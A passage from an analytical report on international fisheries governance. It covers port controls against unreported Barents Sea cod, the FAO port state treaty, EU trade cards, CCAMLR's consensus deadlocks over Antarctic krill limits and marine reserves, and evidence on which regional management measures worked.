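| 2004 | 117,000 | About 100,000 | 486,000 |
| 2005 | 166,000 | About 100,000 | 485,000 |
| 2006 | 67,100 | 80,000 | 471,000 |
| 2007 | 41,087 | About 40,000 | 424,000 |
| 2008 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 430,000 |
| 2009 | 0 | No cases found | 525,000 |

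Both series end at about zero, but they differ widely on how much of the decline the port scheme could have caused. In ICES's figures, 60 percent of the fall from the 2005 peak came in 2006, before the scheme applied, compared with only about a fifth in the Norwegian figures.

Better information may explain part of the gap. Norway first estimated the 2006 overfishing at 117,000 tonnes, then cut the figure to 80,000 after exchanging data with Russian authorities. If ICES's 2005 figure was too high by the same proportion, the true amount was about 114,000 tonnes, and the drop in 2006 was much smaller than it looks.

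Some of the early decline was probably real, because Norway and Russia had tightened their rules on transfers at sea. From 2005 their vessels had to report a transfer 24 hours in advance and could transfer fish only to ships registered in countries that took part in NEAFC's control scheme. WWF also credits new port agreements between individual countries and voluntary steps by seafood companies.

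Larger quotas cannot explain the decline in unreported catch up to 2008. ICES's estimate of it fell by 91 percent between 2005 and 2008, while the catch limit also fell, by 11 percent. Quotas may have mattered more at other times. The first wave of cheating faded as the limit nearly doubled between 1992 and 1994. The limit rose again from 2009, reaching a million tonnes in 2013, which would have made it easier for skippers to stay honest once the cheating had stopped.

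The evidence that Norwegian and Russian enforcement improved is mixed. Norway's auditors found that its fisheries directorate had more resources and new technical aids, but that the coastguard was making fewer inspections at sea. In 2011 the two countries still had not carried out their decisions to exchange information on satellite tracking, transfers at sea and landings in third countries.

Another possible cause is rising incomes in northwest Russia, which made it more attractive to sell cod there. Many more vessels started landing in Murmansk and Arkhangelsk. But the port scheme had also made European ports less profitable for cheats, so the two causes are hard to separate. According to The Fish Site, Norway's fisheries minister also gave some credit to EU catch certificates, but importers did not need those until 2010.

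The port scheme therefore looks like a major cause of the fall after 2006, but it seems to account for less of the total decline than a comparison of 2005 and 2009 would suggest. The low figures for 2009 and 2010 are also fairly credible, since ICES's *Cod in Subareas I and II (Northeast Arctic cod)* (2011) attributes them to a joint Norwegian-Russian analysis group, which gave Russia less reason to call them a Norwegian invention.

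### Legal catches can still be too high

Norway and Russia had also been setting the legal quota above scientific advice. For 2000 they allowed 390,000 tonnes when scientists advised 110,000. According to *Stock-Shifts and Regime Resilience in the Barents Sea*, a chapter in the same book as Stokke's, Norwegian negotiators accepted a limit far above the advice the day before the 1999 talks ended, because they feared having no agreement. Port checks cannot correct a quota that is set too high, because inspectors only check whether trawlers have kept to their quotas.

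The cod later became very plentiful, then declined. In 2025 the spawning stock was about 330,000 tonnes, its lowest since 2000, although the official series shows no unreported catch through 2024. Relatively few young fish had survived over the previous decade. The countries' management procedure also limited quota changes to 20 percent a year, which kept fishing pressure above its target for several years as the stock shrank.

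Scientists advised no more than 312,667 tonnes for 2027, according to JRN-AFWG (2026). The two governments agreed on 325,000, as Sedova (2026) reports in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*. They have now exceeded the advice three years in a row, but the excess has shrunk from 9 percent to 4.

Nilsen (2026) notes in *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* that the two countries reached the agreement during disputes over access to fishing grounds and ports. High North News' *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026* reports that a year earlier Russia had announced it was suspending its participation in the joint commission's working groups. It was unclear whether this meant all the groups. If it includes the one that compares satellite data with landings, the two countries could lose their shared way of detecting renewed cheating.

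### When the next port stays open

Fishing crews can avoid a single closed port by landing their catch elsewhere. Stokke compares such a port to a police officer waiting at one highway exit for speeding drivers. Norway had this problem in the 1990s, when as many as 80 Icelandic trawlers fished for cod in the Loophole, a pocket of high seas between the Norwegian and Russian zones. Norway barred these catches from its ports in 1993, but the Icelandic crews took their fish home.

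Norway then blacklisted the vessels. A trawler that had fished in the Loophole could not get a licence for Norwegian waters, even under a new owner, which lowered its value to buyers who wanted to fish there. This may have helped persuade Iceland to settle in 1999, but Stokke thinks the main reasons were poor catches in the Loophole and the permanent share of the cod quota that Iceland received. After the deal, Norway took the Icelandic vessels off the blacklist, which was supposed to be permanent.

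A rough calculation shows why coverage matters. At WWF's implied price of about €2,250 a tonne, a cargo ship with 1,000 tonnes of illegal cod carries fish worth €2.25 million. If the ship costs €20,000 a day to run and the next open port is five days farther away, the detour costs €100,000, or about 4 percent of the cargo's value. A 30-day detour costs €600,000, or 27 percent, and buyers at the distant port may pay less.

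NEAFC could impose large costs because its members control most of the ports near the fishing grounds. It also shares its blacklist with NAFO, its counterpart across the Atlantic. Of the 20 vessels on NEAFC's confirmed list in 2007, six were being scrapped, nine were stuck in members' ports and five were operating outside the northeast Atlantic. The last five show that even a well-coordinated regional ban can push some illegal fishing into other waters.

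### A treaty for the world's ports

Governments copied core parts of the NEAFC procedure in FAO's Agreement on Port State Measures, adopted in 2009 and in force since 2016. A foreign vessel carrying fish not yet landed must ask permission to enter a member's port. The request states the vessel's identity, fishing permits, catch and any transfers at sea. If officials have enough proof of illegal fishing, such as the vessel's presence on an RFMO's blacklist, they must refuse entry or let the vessel in only to inspect it.

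If officials find after a vessel has arrived that it has no valid fishing permit, or have reasonable grounds to suspect it of illegal fishing, they must stop it from landing fish, refuelling or taking on supplies. The treaty makes exceptions for emergencies and for the safety of the crew.

When a port turns a vessel away, it notifies the flag state and, where appropriate, coastal states and RFMOs. Inspectors also send their reports to the flag state. In 2023 FAO launched an electronic system for sharing this information, so that officials in one port can see what happened at the vessel's previous port. Regional bodies have adapted their rules to fit the treaty, as NAFO's *Amendments to Chapter VII (Port State Control) and Chapter VIII* (2016) did for the northwest Atlantic.

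The global treaty is weaker than NEAFC's scheme in some important ways. NEAFC requires a port to ask the flag state for confirmation of every foreign landing, while the treaty lets the port decide when to ask. The treaty also sets no minimum percentage of landings to inspect. It does not cover a port state's own vessels, so it would not have stopped the Icelandic trawlers from landing Loophole cod at home.

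China joined in 2025, when the treaty had about 80 parties, counting the EU as one. Taiwan has one of the largest distant-water fleets but cannot join, because only states and regional organizations can be members and the UN does not treat Taiwan as a state. Taiwan can apply the rules at its port of Kaohsiung only voluntarily.

Joining does not guarantee thorough inspections either. Critics use the term "port of convenience" for a port where illegal operators expect few questions. Such a port earns fees and supplies local factories with fish, while most of the damage falls on other countries' stocks. A government may also lack trained inspectors or have private companies running its docks.

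The treaty's worldwide effect is much harder to measure than NEAFC's. Scientists could estimate the cheating in the Barents Sea because a known fleet with satellite trackers was fishing a well-studied stock. If blacklisted vessels stop visiting a port elsewhere, their owners may have given up illegal fishing, changed the vessels' names or found another port.

### Yellow and red cards

The EU also uses its market to pressure governments. If the European Commission finds that a country is failing to control its fishing fleet, it issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and discusses reforms with the government. If those talks fail, the country can get a red card, and the EU stops importing fish caught by that country's vessels. Even exporters that follow the rules would lose sales, which gives them a reason to press their own government to act.

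The EU gave Thailand, a major seafood exporter, a yellow card in April 2015. Thailand's military government rewrote the fisheries law by decree, required satellite trackers on larger boats and opened centres to inspect vessels as they left port and returned. The country joined the port treaty in 2016, and the EU withdrew the card in January 2019.

The reforms followed the warning so quickly that it must have had some effect, but Thailand was also under American pressure over forced labour on its boats. After the threat passed, fishing groups campaigned to relax the rules, and parliament took up amendments in 2024. A warning can push a government to adopt reforms without creating lasting support for them at home.

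Cameroon received a yellow card in 2021 and a red card in January 2023. The Commission objected that Cameroon kept registering fishing vessels that worked outside its waters without monitoring them properly. Import bans are poorly suited to this problem because a registry can keep collecting fees from owners who sell their fish outside the EU, and an owner who needs the EU market can move to another flag.

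Many developing countries object to trade measures because the force of these measures depends on the size of the market behind them. Stokke notes that this favours states that are already powerful. Cameroon could not threaten the EU in the same way if European vessels fished illegally off West Africa. The Commission also cannot card EU members, whose fleets come under separate EU controls. By 2024 it had warned Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Vietnam, but not China, which has the largest distant-water fleet. China is much harder to threaten, so the omission may reflect the Commission's caution more than China's record.

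World trade law offers some protection against abuse. Stokke draws three tests from past disputes: whether a government tried less restrictive measures first, whether conservation was its main purpose, and whether it left other countries reasonable freedom to make their own rules. Measures that many countries adopt together pass these tests more easily, since one government has less chance to shape them to benefit its own industry. ICCAT's members had jointly banned some tuna and swordfish imports from countries whose fleets broke its rules, and by 2009 none of those countries had complained to the World Trade Organization.

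## Antarctic krill and marine reserves: deciding by consensus

The members of CCAMLR agreed on catch documents and blacklists for toothfish, and the old illegal fleet has gone. But the same governments have failed for ten years in a row to create a new marine reserve in the Southern Ocean. In 2024 they also did not renew a rule that spread out the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat. Most members wanted the reserves and the rule, but CCAMLR's treaty lets a single member block a decision.

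### A decision that nobody opposes

Article XII of the treaty requires members to decide matters of substance by consensus. They also need consensus to decide whether a matter is one of substance, so a majority cannot avoid the rule by calling a new reserve a procedural question.

Consensus means that no member formally objects. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent, perhaps to avoid blame or because it wants others to stay silent about something else. This makes consensus easier to reach than a unanimous vote in favour, but much harder than a majority. If each of CCAMLR's 27 members (26 countries and the European Union) independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.95²⁷, or about 25 percent. With a three-quarters majority, the proposal would pass almost every time. Real governments don't decide independently, because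 a government that objects alone faces pressure from the other 26 and can share the blame if another joins it.

Goldsworthy traces the consensus rule to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, whose parties chose it to deal with their legal and political differences. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of these claims. The treaty set the disputes aside without settling them. No claimant would have wanted the others to outvote it on waters it considered its own, and neither superpower would have accepted rules made by the other's allies. The treaty's parties kept the consensus rule when they wrote CCAMLR's convention in 1980.

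Members can also opt out of a measure within 90 days of its adoption, much as in NAFO. But a government that opposes a reserve does better to block it, because it can't be seen ignoring a rule that was never adopted.

### How the Ross Sea reserve passed

CCAMLR has created two reserves on the high seas. The first, south of the South Orkney Islands, dates from 2009 and covers 95,000 square kilometres. The second, in the Ross Sea, is about twenty times as large, and CCAMLR approved it only after years of refusals. The United States and New Zealand proposed it jointly in 2012. At a special meeting in 2013, Russia questioned whether CCAMLR had the legal power to create reserves at all.

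The proponents made three main concessions:

- **Boundaries.** The 2013 proposal covered about 2.3 million square kilometres. The final reserve covers 1.55 million, or about 2 million including the water under the Ross Ice Shelf.
- **Research fishing.** Boats may not fish commercially in about 1.1 million square kilometres. In the rest, they can catch some krill or toothfish under research rules.
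- **Duration.** The reserve lasts 35 years from December 2017. It then expires unless members agree by consensus to continue it.

China accepted the reserve in 2015, after the proponents had added a zone for krill research, which left Russia as the only country refusing. Russia agreed in October 2016, at a meeting with a Russian chair and after talks between the US secretary of state, John Kerry, and Russia's foreign minister. The deal also did not change the total catch limit for Ross Sea toothfish, so Russian boats lost some fishing grounds but could keep fishing for toothfish.

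It is hard to say which of these mattered most. In a statement carried by Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), Kerry credits science, negotiation and persistence equally, but a negotiator could be expected to say that. Russia's isolation probably helped, since Russia could no longer share the blame with China.

Relations among members are worse now. In 2025 Ukraine told the commission that Russian authorities in occupied Crimea had imprisoned the biologist Leonid Pshenichnov over his work for Ukraine's CCAMLR delegation. Russia replied that matters concerning Russian citizens were its own business, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025). But the stalemate over reserves began several years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot be its main cause.

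### Who has to prove what?

Members are considering four more reserves. Nineteen members sponsor the proposal for one off East Antarctica, which its supporters have been revising for 12 years. Two would cover parts of the Weddell Sea. Argentina and Chile proposed the fourth, around the Antarctic Peninsula, in 2017. *Antarctic ecosystems on the line* (For the Ocean, 2025) puts the total area of the four at 4.6 million square kilometres, or 13 percent of the Southern Ocean. Existing reserves, including those in national waters, cover another 13 percent.

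Russia argues that the sponsors have shown no threat from fishing or climate change that would make reserves urgent. It accepts that CCAMLR should use the best available data, but says the data must also be sufficient to justify closing a particular area. It wants the East Antarctic proposal split into three, each with its own expiry date and research plan. It also wants members to stop discussing new reserves until they have rewritten the general rules for creating them.

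China makes a similar case. It objects that the 2011 general rules do not define a reserve, specify what baseline data a proposal needs or require an expiry date. It also complains that many members demand less scientific evidence for a reserve than for a larger krill catch. Both countries stress that the treaty defines conservation to include "rational use", which means fishing. Russia adds that members review fishing rules every year but a reserve proposal only once.

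The sponsors reply that the treaty calls for the best scientific evidence available, and that no amount of data would satisfy a test as vague as "sufficient". Their first Weddell Sea proposal draws on more than 100 layers of data. They see no need to show a threat, because a reserve can protect typical habitats before anyone damages them and give scientists an unfished area for comparison. In their view, Russia and China are the ones applying a double standard, because they ask more of reserves than of fisheries.

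Each side is partly right. A reserve with no end date is close to permanent, because removing it would also take consensus. That is a fair reason to want stronger evidence for such a reserve than for a catch limit, which members can change next year. The demand for research plans is less convincing. CCAMLR's scientists have endorsed a plan for the Ross Sea, but the commission has not adopted it because some members think it inadequate. Russia argues that without an adopted plan nobody can tell whether the reserve works. Since adopting the plan takes consensus, a member can help block it and then object that no plan has been adopted.

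The scientific arguments may also serve other interests. China is expanding its krill fleet, which grew from four to five large trawlers in 2025, according to Mongabay. Russia has not fished for Antarctic krill in about two decades, although CCAMLR licensed one Russian trawler in 2024. Mongabay also mentions reported Russian oil finds in the Weddell Sea, where the Antarctic Treaty system bans extraction. The head of Aker BioMarine, a Norwegian krill company that talks to both governments, gave the simpler explanation that they feel nobody listens to them.

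### How much krill, and where

Most krill fishing takes place in Area 48, which covers about 3.5 million square kilometres of the southwest Atlantic. CCAMLR sets two catch limits there. The larger is 5.61 million tonnes a year, but until members divide that amount among smaller areas, boats have to stop at a "trigger level" of 620,000 tonnes. The trigger is the sum of the highest catches that had been reported in each part of Area 48 when members adopted it, so it has no direct connection to the size of the stock. The Fish Site puts it at about 11 percent of the larger limit and under 1 percent of an estimated 63 million tonnes of krill.

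So the fleet is in no danger of wiping out krill across the region. But penguins raising chicks can only feed within reach of their colonies, so a few trawlers working nearby may leave them short even when krill are plentiful elsewhere. A second rule, Conservation Measure 51-07, therefore divided the 620,000-tonne trigger among four areas. At most 25 percent (155,000 tonnes) could come from around the Antarctic Peninsula, 45 percent each from around the South Orkneys and South Georgia, and 15 percent from around the South Sandwich Islands. The shares added up to 130 percent so that boats could follow the krill and avoid ice, but the total catch still could not exceed the trigger.

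That rule expired because members failed to renew it at their 2024 meeting. The next season, the fleet reached the trigger for the first time and the fishery closed early, in August 2025. Boats had caught 624,917 tonnes. About 58 percent of that, roughly 362,000 tonnes, came from near the Peninsula, 2.3 times the old limit for those waters. CCAMLR's scientists concluded that the catch there could not have been so high under the old rule, and that the trigger alone was not a precautionary limit.

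China disagrees, pointing out that every vessel obeyed the remaining rule and that nobody has shown harm to the ecosystem. CCAMLR's own science gives this argument some support. In 2022 many members accepted 668,101 tonnes as the best available estimate of a safe limit for the Peninsula waters alone, far more than boats took in 2025. But according to the United States, the scientists had assumed that members would spread the catch over smaller areas. The lack of evidence after one season also means little, because CCAMLR is still designing the monitoring that could detect harm.

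In 2026 the fleet reached the trigger on August 12, more than three months before the end of the season (Walters 2026, *The krill crisis*). Only about 11 vessels took part, but they raced to fish because no country or company had its own share of the catch. The area limits kept the fishing from concentrating near the Peninsula but did not stop the race.

### Higher catches in return for a reserve

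Krill companies want a higher catch limit, and most governments want a reserve around the Antarctic Peninsula. Either side can block the other, so an obvious solution is to adopt both at once. In 2023 members agreed to develop the two together, a process they call harmonization, and the next year they held a symposium on it in South Korea. Argentina and Chile reduced the closed areas in their proposal to leave more room for fishing.

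At the 2024 meeting, CCAMLR's members considered a package that combined higher krill catch limits with permanent and seasonal closures. They failed to agree on it, and the old area limits lapsed. Accounts differ on who was responsible. Walters writes that China and Russia blocked the renewal of the limits, while the United States and Australia blamed "one Member". China says that nobody asked for the limits to expire and that they ended under their own terms. It blames the members who insisted on a package, saying that CCAMLR's scientists had already agreed on a larger catch.

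Norway tried again in 2025 with a plan that, according to Mongabay, would have raised the catch limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes. Chile said it would accept no increase without the reserve. Most members eventually offered to settle for a two-year measure that postponed the reserve, and many were willing to restore the old area limits unchanged. China called restoring them an "outdated path". According to New Zealand, one member would agree to spread out the catch only in return for a large increase in the limit, and its terms lacked adequate closures. The meeting ended without a deal, though all sides had said they disliked the existing situation.

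The trade is difficult partly because members usually revise catch limits every year or two, while the reserve would stay closed for decades. A government that accepts the reserve in return for more krill has to trust the others not to block the krill limit later. If the higher limit comes first, the reserve's supporters have to trust the others not to block the reserve, and they have already given away their best bargaining chip. Tying the two together legally would help, for example by suspending either one if the other lapsed.

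The October 2026 meeting also ended without a reserve or new krill rules. But members agreed to hold talks on both before the 2027 meeting, and China introduced its own reserve proposal, Eco News reports. This account comes from Antarctica2030, a campaign that wants to show momentum, so its claim that the deadlock is starting to break deserves some caution. China's proposal is still a real change, because a country promoting its own reserve needs the other members' consent and has something to trade. In Heath (2026), *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, the head of an alliance of conservation groups acknowledges progress but regrets that there were "no meaningful outcomes".

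### Who gains when nothing is decided

When a government vetoes a proposal, the result is whatever would happen without a decision. The veto's value to that government therefore depends on this default, which varies widely among CCAMLR's measures.

| Decision | What happens without consensus | Who gains from blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing the krill area limits | They lapse, and boats can take all 620,000 tonnes near the Peninsula | Those who want to fish there |
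| Raising the krill trigger | It stays at 620,000 tonnes | Those who want less fishing |
| Creating a new reserve | The waters stay under ordinary fishing rules | Those who oppose the reserve |
| Abolishing the Ross Sea reserve before 2052 | It stays | Those who support the reserve |
| Renewing it in 2052 | It lapses | Those who oppose it |

The first two rows concern the same fishery and the same countries. China could not get a higher trigger in 2025 because the trigger has no expiry date, and Chile and others refused to raise it. The area limits had expired, so those countries needed China's agreement to restore them and did not get it. If the area limits had been written to last until members replaced them, the fleet could have taken only 155,000 tonnes near the Peninsula in 2025, and China would have had to offer other members something to get the limits changed.

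The consensus rule also explains why both sides care so much about expiry dates. China says a mandatory end date would improve the management of reserves, but it would also give every opponent a second chance to veto them, when they came up for renewal. Russia's plan to move the two existing reserves under new rules, which would also require consensus, could give opponents an even earlier chance to block them.

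Negotiators often accept an expiry date because it makes a reluctant government willing to try a rule. This can work well if every party will still want some rule when it expires, but it is much riskier if one party would be happy with none. The trigger itself was easier to agree on because catches were then far below it, so it did not restrict anyone's fishing for decades.

One remedy would be to make failure to agree worse for everyone, for instance by closing the fishery whenever the area limits lapse. Krill companies would then press their governments to reach agreement. But a country with no krill fleet would lose nothing from a closure and could use it to win concessions on other subjects. Something similar has already happened with toothfish.

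### The missing toothfish limit at South Georgia

Britain governs South Georgia, and Argentina claims it. CCAMLR used to set a catch limit for toothfish around the island, based on its scientists' advice. Since 2021 Russia has refused to accept one. The other members say Russia has no scientific basis for this, and in 2024 many of them recorded that view in the official report. Russia did agree to a limit of 3,430 tonnes for icefish in the same waters for 2025/26, so it does not oppose all fishing there.

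A rule from 1986 requires CCAMLR to set limits for the species that boats may fish around South Georgia. Argentina, Russia and China conclude that without a limit nobody may fish for toothfish there. Britain disagrees and licenses vessels under its own rules. It argues that the 1986 rule requires the commission to "establish such limitations or other measures, as necessary", but does not prohibit fishing if the commission fails to do so. Norway supports this reading.

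Most other countries stopped fishing there. The United States, the main importer, stopped accepting the fish, and Argentina cites an American court ruling that upheld the refusal. Russia wants CCAMLR to blacklist two British vessels, the *Argos Helena* and the *Nordic Prince*, but blacklisting also requires consensus, so Britain can block it.

Britain's position is understandable, because otherwise Russia could close a well-managed fishery without losing anything itself. Argentina's worry is also serious. If each government may set its own limit when members fail to agree, any member could block a limit and then fish as it likes, which Argentina says would be "the beginning of the end of the Convention". One more sentence in the 1986 rule could have prevented the dispute, for example by saying that the last agreed limit stays in force until members adopt another.

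### Ways around a veto

Many observers blame the consensus rule for the deadlock. In *The Antarctic Deadlock*, Hong (2025) wants governments to explore voting thresholds that protect minorities but do not let one state block everyone else. To get reserves approved, the threshold would have to allow for two objections, because China and Russia both oppose them. But an amendment to CCAMLR's treaty takes effect only when every member has ratified it, so both countries would have to agree to give up their vetoes. They could also use the existing opt-out, and a krill limit that did not bind China's trawlers would be much less effective.

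Consensus also works better in CCAMLR's routine work than the disputes in the news suggest. At the deadlocked 2025 meeting, members still adopted dozens of catch limits and other measures, and created a register of the ships that collect catches at sea. But they could not agree to require faster satellite reports or international observers on every krill vessel, so vetoes affect enforcement too.

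A good chair can help by drafting a text that no member has to see as a defeat. CCAMLR has no formal procedure for producing such a text when one or two members hold out. In 2025 the United States drafted a resolution to record what members seemed to agree on, and even that failed. A commentary in South Africa Today (2026) expressed hope that a British chair would make 2026 different. But Britain co-sponsors one of the Weddell Sea proposals and is in a dispute with Russia and Argentina over toothfish, so it is not an obvious mediator.

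Countries and companies can also restrict their own fishing without a consensus decision. Chile's krill industry left the Peninsula waters in 2025 once the catch there reached the old limit of 155,000 tonnes, but other fleets then caught about 207,000 tonnes more. Voluntary closures by ARK, an association of krill companies, have worked better. They cover more than 74,000 square kilometres where penguins feed, and China says all vessels respected them in the 2024/25 season. The fishery has so few vessels that companies can easily see who fishes in closed waters. But the companies themselves chose which waters to close, and according to some CCAMLR members, ARK did not keep a separate promise to spread its catch as the lapsed rule had required.

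The new high-seas biodiversity treaty offers another way to create reserves. Its members can do so by a three-quarters vote if they have exhausted efforts to reach consensus. But the treaty must not undermine existing bodies such as CCAMLR, and where such a body already has authority over fishing, members can mostly only recommend measures to it. Their decisions would not bind Russia, which has not joined. Claimant states may also be reluctant to let a global conference make rules for Antarctic waters. At CCAMLR's 2025 meeting, most members wanted to send an observer to the treaty's meetings, partly to defend CCAMLR's authority. Russia thought it was too early, so there was no consensus and CCAMLR sent nobody.

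## Which measures worked, and under what conditions

The ten cases differ in their voting rules, but also in several other ways that could explain why some measures worked and others did not. The comparison includes flags of convenience, which are not a fishery, because vessel owners use them to escape the rules of many fisheries.

| Case | Claimants | Entry closed? | Shares agreed? | How cheating was detected | What a cheat lost | Result |
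|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska halibut | One government | Yes | Yes, from 1995 | Buyers' landing records | Part of next year's quota, or the fish | Season up from 2–3 days to about 8 months |
| Eastern Atlantic bluefin | About 50 | Partly | Yes, with disputes | Catch documents, observers, cameras | Part of later quotas | Spawning stock up from 150,000 to 500,000 tonnes |
| Northwest Atlantic turbot | 13 | Partly | Yes, after 1995 | Observers, inspections | Often little | Catch over a fifth above the limit in the mid-2000s |
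| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | 7 | No | By four of the seven | Governments publish their quotas | Very little | Catch 39 percent above advice on average since 2010 |
| Pacific skipjack | 8 sellers | In members' waters | Yes, in fishing days | Satellite tracking | Some of next year's days | Revenue up from $160 million to $502 million, 2010–2024 |
| Eastern Pacific dolphins | 14 | To vessels without a limit | Yes, per vessel | An observer on every trip | The right to set on dolphins that year | Deaths down 77 percent in 1993 |
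| Flags of convenience | Any state | No | No | Satellite and ownership records | Often only the flag | Almost a fifth of high-seas fishing unregulated or without public authorization |
| Patagonian toothfish | 27, plus outsiders | On paper | Not the main dispute | Catch documents, patrols | The catch, sometimes the ship | Illegal catch down about 91 percent, 1997–2007 |
| Barents Sea cod | 2 main owners | Mostly | Yes | Port checks against quotas and satellite data | The cargo | Unreported catch down from 166,000 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009 |
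| Antarctic krill | 27 | Partly | No | Vessel reports | Nothing, since boats broke no rule | Catch near the Peninsula 2.3 times the lapsed limit |

Counting claimants can overstate how many parties a deal needs. ICCAT has about 50 members, but according to *Impact of stock health on fish prices*, six of them (counting the EU as one) caught at least 89 percent of the Atlantic bluefin in 2016. A deal among those six would have covered most of the catch.

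### More fish, more money or better compliance

Of the results in the table, only the one for bluefin is an increase in fish. The skipjack figure is income, and most of the others describe what boats did. One kind of success often came without the others. According to official figures, unreported fishing for Barents Sea cod stopped years before the stock shrank. Halibut boats stayed within their catch limit, but the stock declined and the limit fell with it. The skipjack sellers tripled their income from a stock that was never depleted.

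Plentiful fish do not guarantee a profit either. *The fishery performance indicators for global tuna fisheries* cites an estimate that the world's fisheries forgo $80 billion in profit a year, partly through overfishing and partly through excessive costs and wasted catch.

### Testing five conditions

**Closed entry.** The skipjack fishery is the best evidence that closing a fishery to outsiders helps. The island states could raise the price of a fishing day because few others could sell access to the same fish. The strongest evidence against it is the northern cod fishery, where Canada had no serious rival for the fish in the late 1980s but still set its catch limit far above the scientific advice. Closing entry keeps newcomers from taking the gains of restraint, but those already in the fishery must still limit their own catch.

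Regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs) have generally handled newcomers poorly. *Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) scored the written rules of 18 RFMOs against recommended practice. Allocation, which covered the admission of new members and provisions for developing countries, scored lowest, averaging 43 percent. Larger memberships may also weaken management. *Management effectiveness of large pelagic fisheries in the high seas* (Pons, Melnychuk and Hilborn, 2018) found less intensive research, management and enforcement in tuna RFMOs with more members. But the study compared only five organizations, and those with more members also tended to have poorer members and more vessels.

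The turbot dispute is the clearest evidence that **agreed shares** help governments cooperate. The European Union objected to NAFO's quotas for a decade and largely stopped once it had a share it could accept. The main counterexample is Barents Sea cod, where Russian trawlers landed large amounts of unreported fish even though Norway and Russia had already settled their shares. Agreed shares can end a dispute between governments without giving skippers a reason to report their catch honestly. Governments can also reach agreement by inflating the total catch limit, as ICCAT's members did in 2006.

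**Limits set by formula.** Southern bluefin tuna has the best record here, since the stock has grown severalfold under a formula called a management procedure. But Japan had already accepted a large quota cut, so the formula doesn't explain all of the growth. Barents Sea cod is again a counterexample, because its formula lowered the quota too slowly while the stock shrank. A formula saves governments from arguing over the quota every year, but it can also commit them to the wrong quota.

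Port checks worked well against cheating in the Barents Sea because NEAFC's members controlled most of the landing places within easy reach, which made ports a chokepoint. Mackerel sellers depend heavily on the EU market, but port checks would not have caught the overfishing, because governments themselves set the excessive quotas and the papers would have been in order.

The toothfish fishery is the strongest evidence that measures work when a powerful group gains from enforcing them. Licensed companies lost quota to poachers, and Australia had ships that could chase the poachers across an ocean. The turbot fishery is evidence against this. Canada also had patrol ships and a strong interest in enforcement, but after the 1995 settlement it had to leave punishment to the flag states, and boats kept exceeding their quotas.

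Evidence from other treaties suggests that power matters most when interests conflict. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, combined two collections of expert-coded cases covering fisheries, pollution, wildlife trade and other problems. In one collection, they measured whether agreements had more effect on compliance when power lay with the states pressing for stronger rules. The correlation was 0.53 where states' interests conflicted most and −0.14 where their interests largely aligned. But even where interests conflicted most, the power of the states pressing for stronger rules had almost no correlation (0.09) with how much the agreement improved the underlying problem. Powerful states may be able to make others follow a rule that is too weak to solve the problem.

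Breitmeier and colleagues also cite a finding that replacing consensus with majority voting helps mainly when the states that want stronger rules already hold most of the power. This is another reason to doubt that changing the voting rule would settle the krill dispute.

### Do better rules mean healthier stocks?

Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly scored regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs) on their rules and on the state of their fish stocks. A stock got three points if it was large enough to produce its maximum sustainable catch and fleets were not taking too much of it, one point if it met only one of these tests, and none if it failed both. The 18 RFMOs averaged 57 percent for their rules. The 14 with enough data on their stocks averaged 49 percent for the state of those stocks, and 32 of the 48 stocks were depleted or overfished.

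The study found no significant link between the two scores and concluded that there was no connection, which goes too far. The correlation was 0.45, and with only 14 organizations it would have had to be about 0.53 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real link of moderate strength. But the correlation also depends on the southern bluefin commission, which scored zero on its only stock. Without that commission, the correlation falls to about 0.24.

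In a larger study, Gabrielle Carmine and colleagues scored 16 RFMOs on 100 questions about their practices. Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) reports an average score of 45.5 out of 100 and, again, no significant link between the scores and the state of the stocks. Carmine suggests that RFMOs often act too late for good rules to help. A link was also harder to find because the scores covered rules in place at the end of 2021, while the stock data came from 2018. Rules adopted between those dates could not have affected the 2018 data.

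Five of the 100 practices were correlated with healthier stocks, including cutting the catch limit after overfishing and banning transfers of fish at sea. Both could plausibly help, but if Carmine and colleagues tested each practice at the usual 5 percent significance level, we would expect about five correlations by chance alone, including some with less healthy stocks.

Official performance reviews give a more favourable picture. The UN General Assembly called for these reviews in 2006. *The influence of performance reviews on regional fisheries management organizations* (Haas, Haward and colleagues, 2019) examined five RFMOs that had been reviewed twice, and scored their progress on the first review's recommendations and on new topics in the second. The most common score was "improving", and only 12 items showed no progress. Decision-making had more of these than any other area, probably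 because changing a consensus rule itself requires consensus.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *International Fisheries Managers' Response to Performance Reviews Insufficient* (2019) argues that governments were not taking enough of the recommended steps. The two assessments are compatible, since "improving" means that members had acted but could do more. New rules also did not reliably bring more fish. NEAFC adopted or updated 40 measures after its first review, but the condition of its haddock worsened.

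### Why do tunas do better than most fish?

FAO's 2026 assessment classes 62.4 percent of the 2,665 stocks it covers as sustainable. *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) puts the figure for tunas at just over 91 percent. The United Nations reports that fleets are still overfishing only two of 23 tuna stocks, whereas in 2017 a third of stocks were classed as unsustainable.

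ISSF's *97% of Global Tuna Catch Comes from Stocks at Healthy Abundance Levels* (2026) puts the share of the catch from healthy stocks ten percentage points higher than it was ten months earlier. Tuna stocks could hardly have grown that fast, so most of the increase is probably due to new assessments of one or more large stocks.

Tunas are among the best-managed fish, even though they cross oceans and dozens of countries with conflicting interests catch them. The simple claim that malign problems usually defeat agreements is therefore wrong.

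The agreements don't necessarily deserve all the credit. FAO's Manuel Barange told Mongabay that valuable tunas attract investment in management, while managing a cheap fish such as Senegalese sardinella could be "financially crippling" (Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026)). Pons and colleagues found that the factors most strongly correlated with the condition of tunas and similar fish lay outside the management system, including stock size, the age at which the fish mature, their price and how much countries depend on the fishery.

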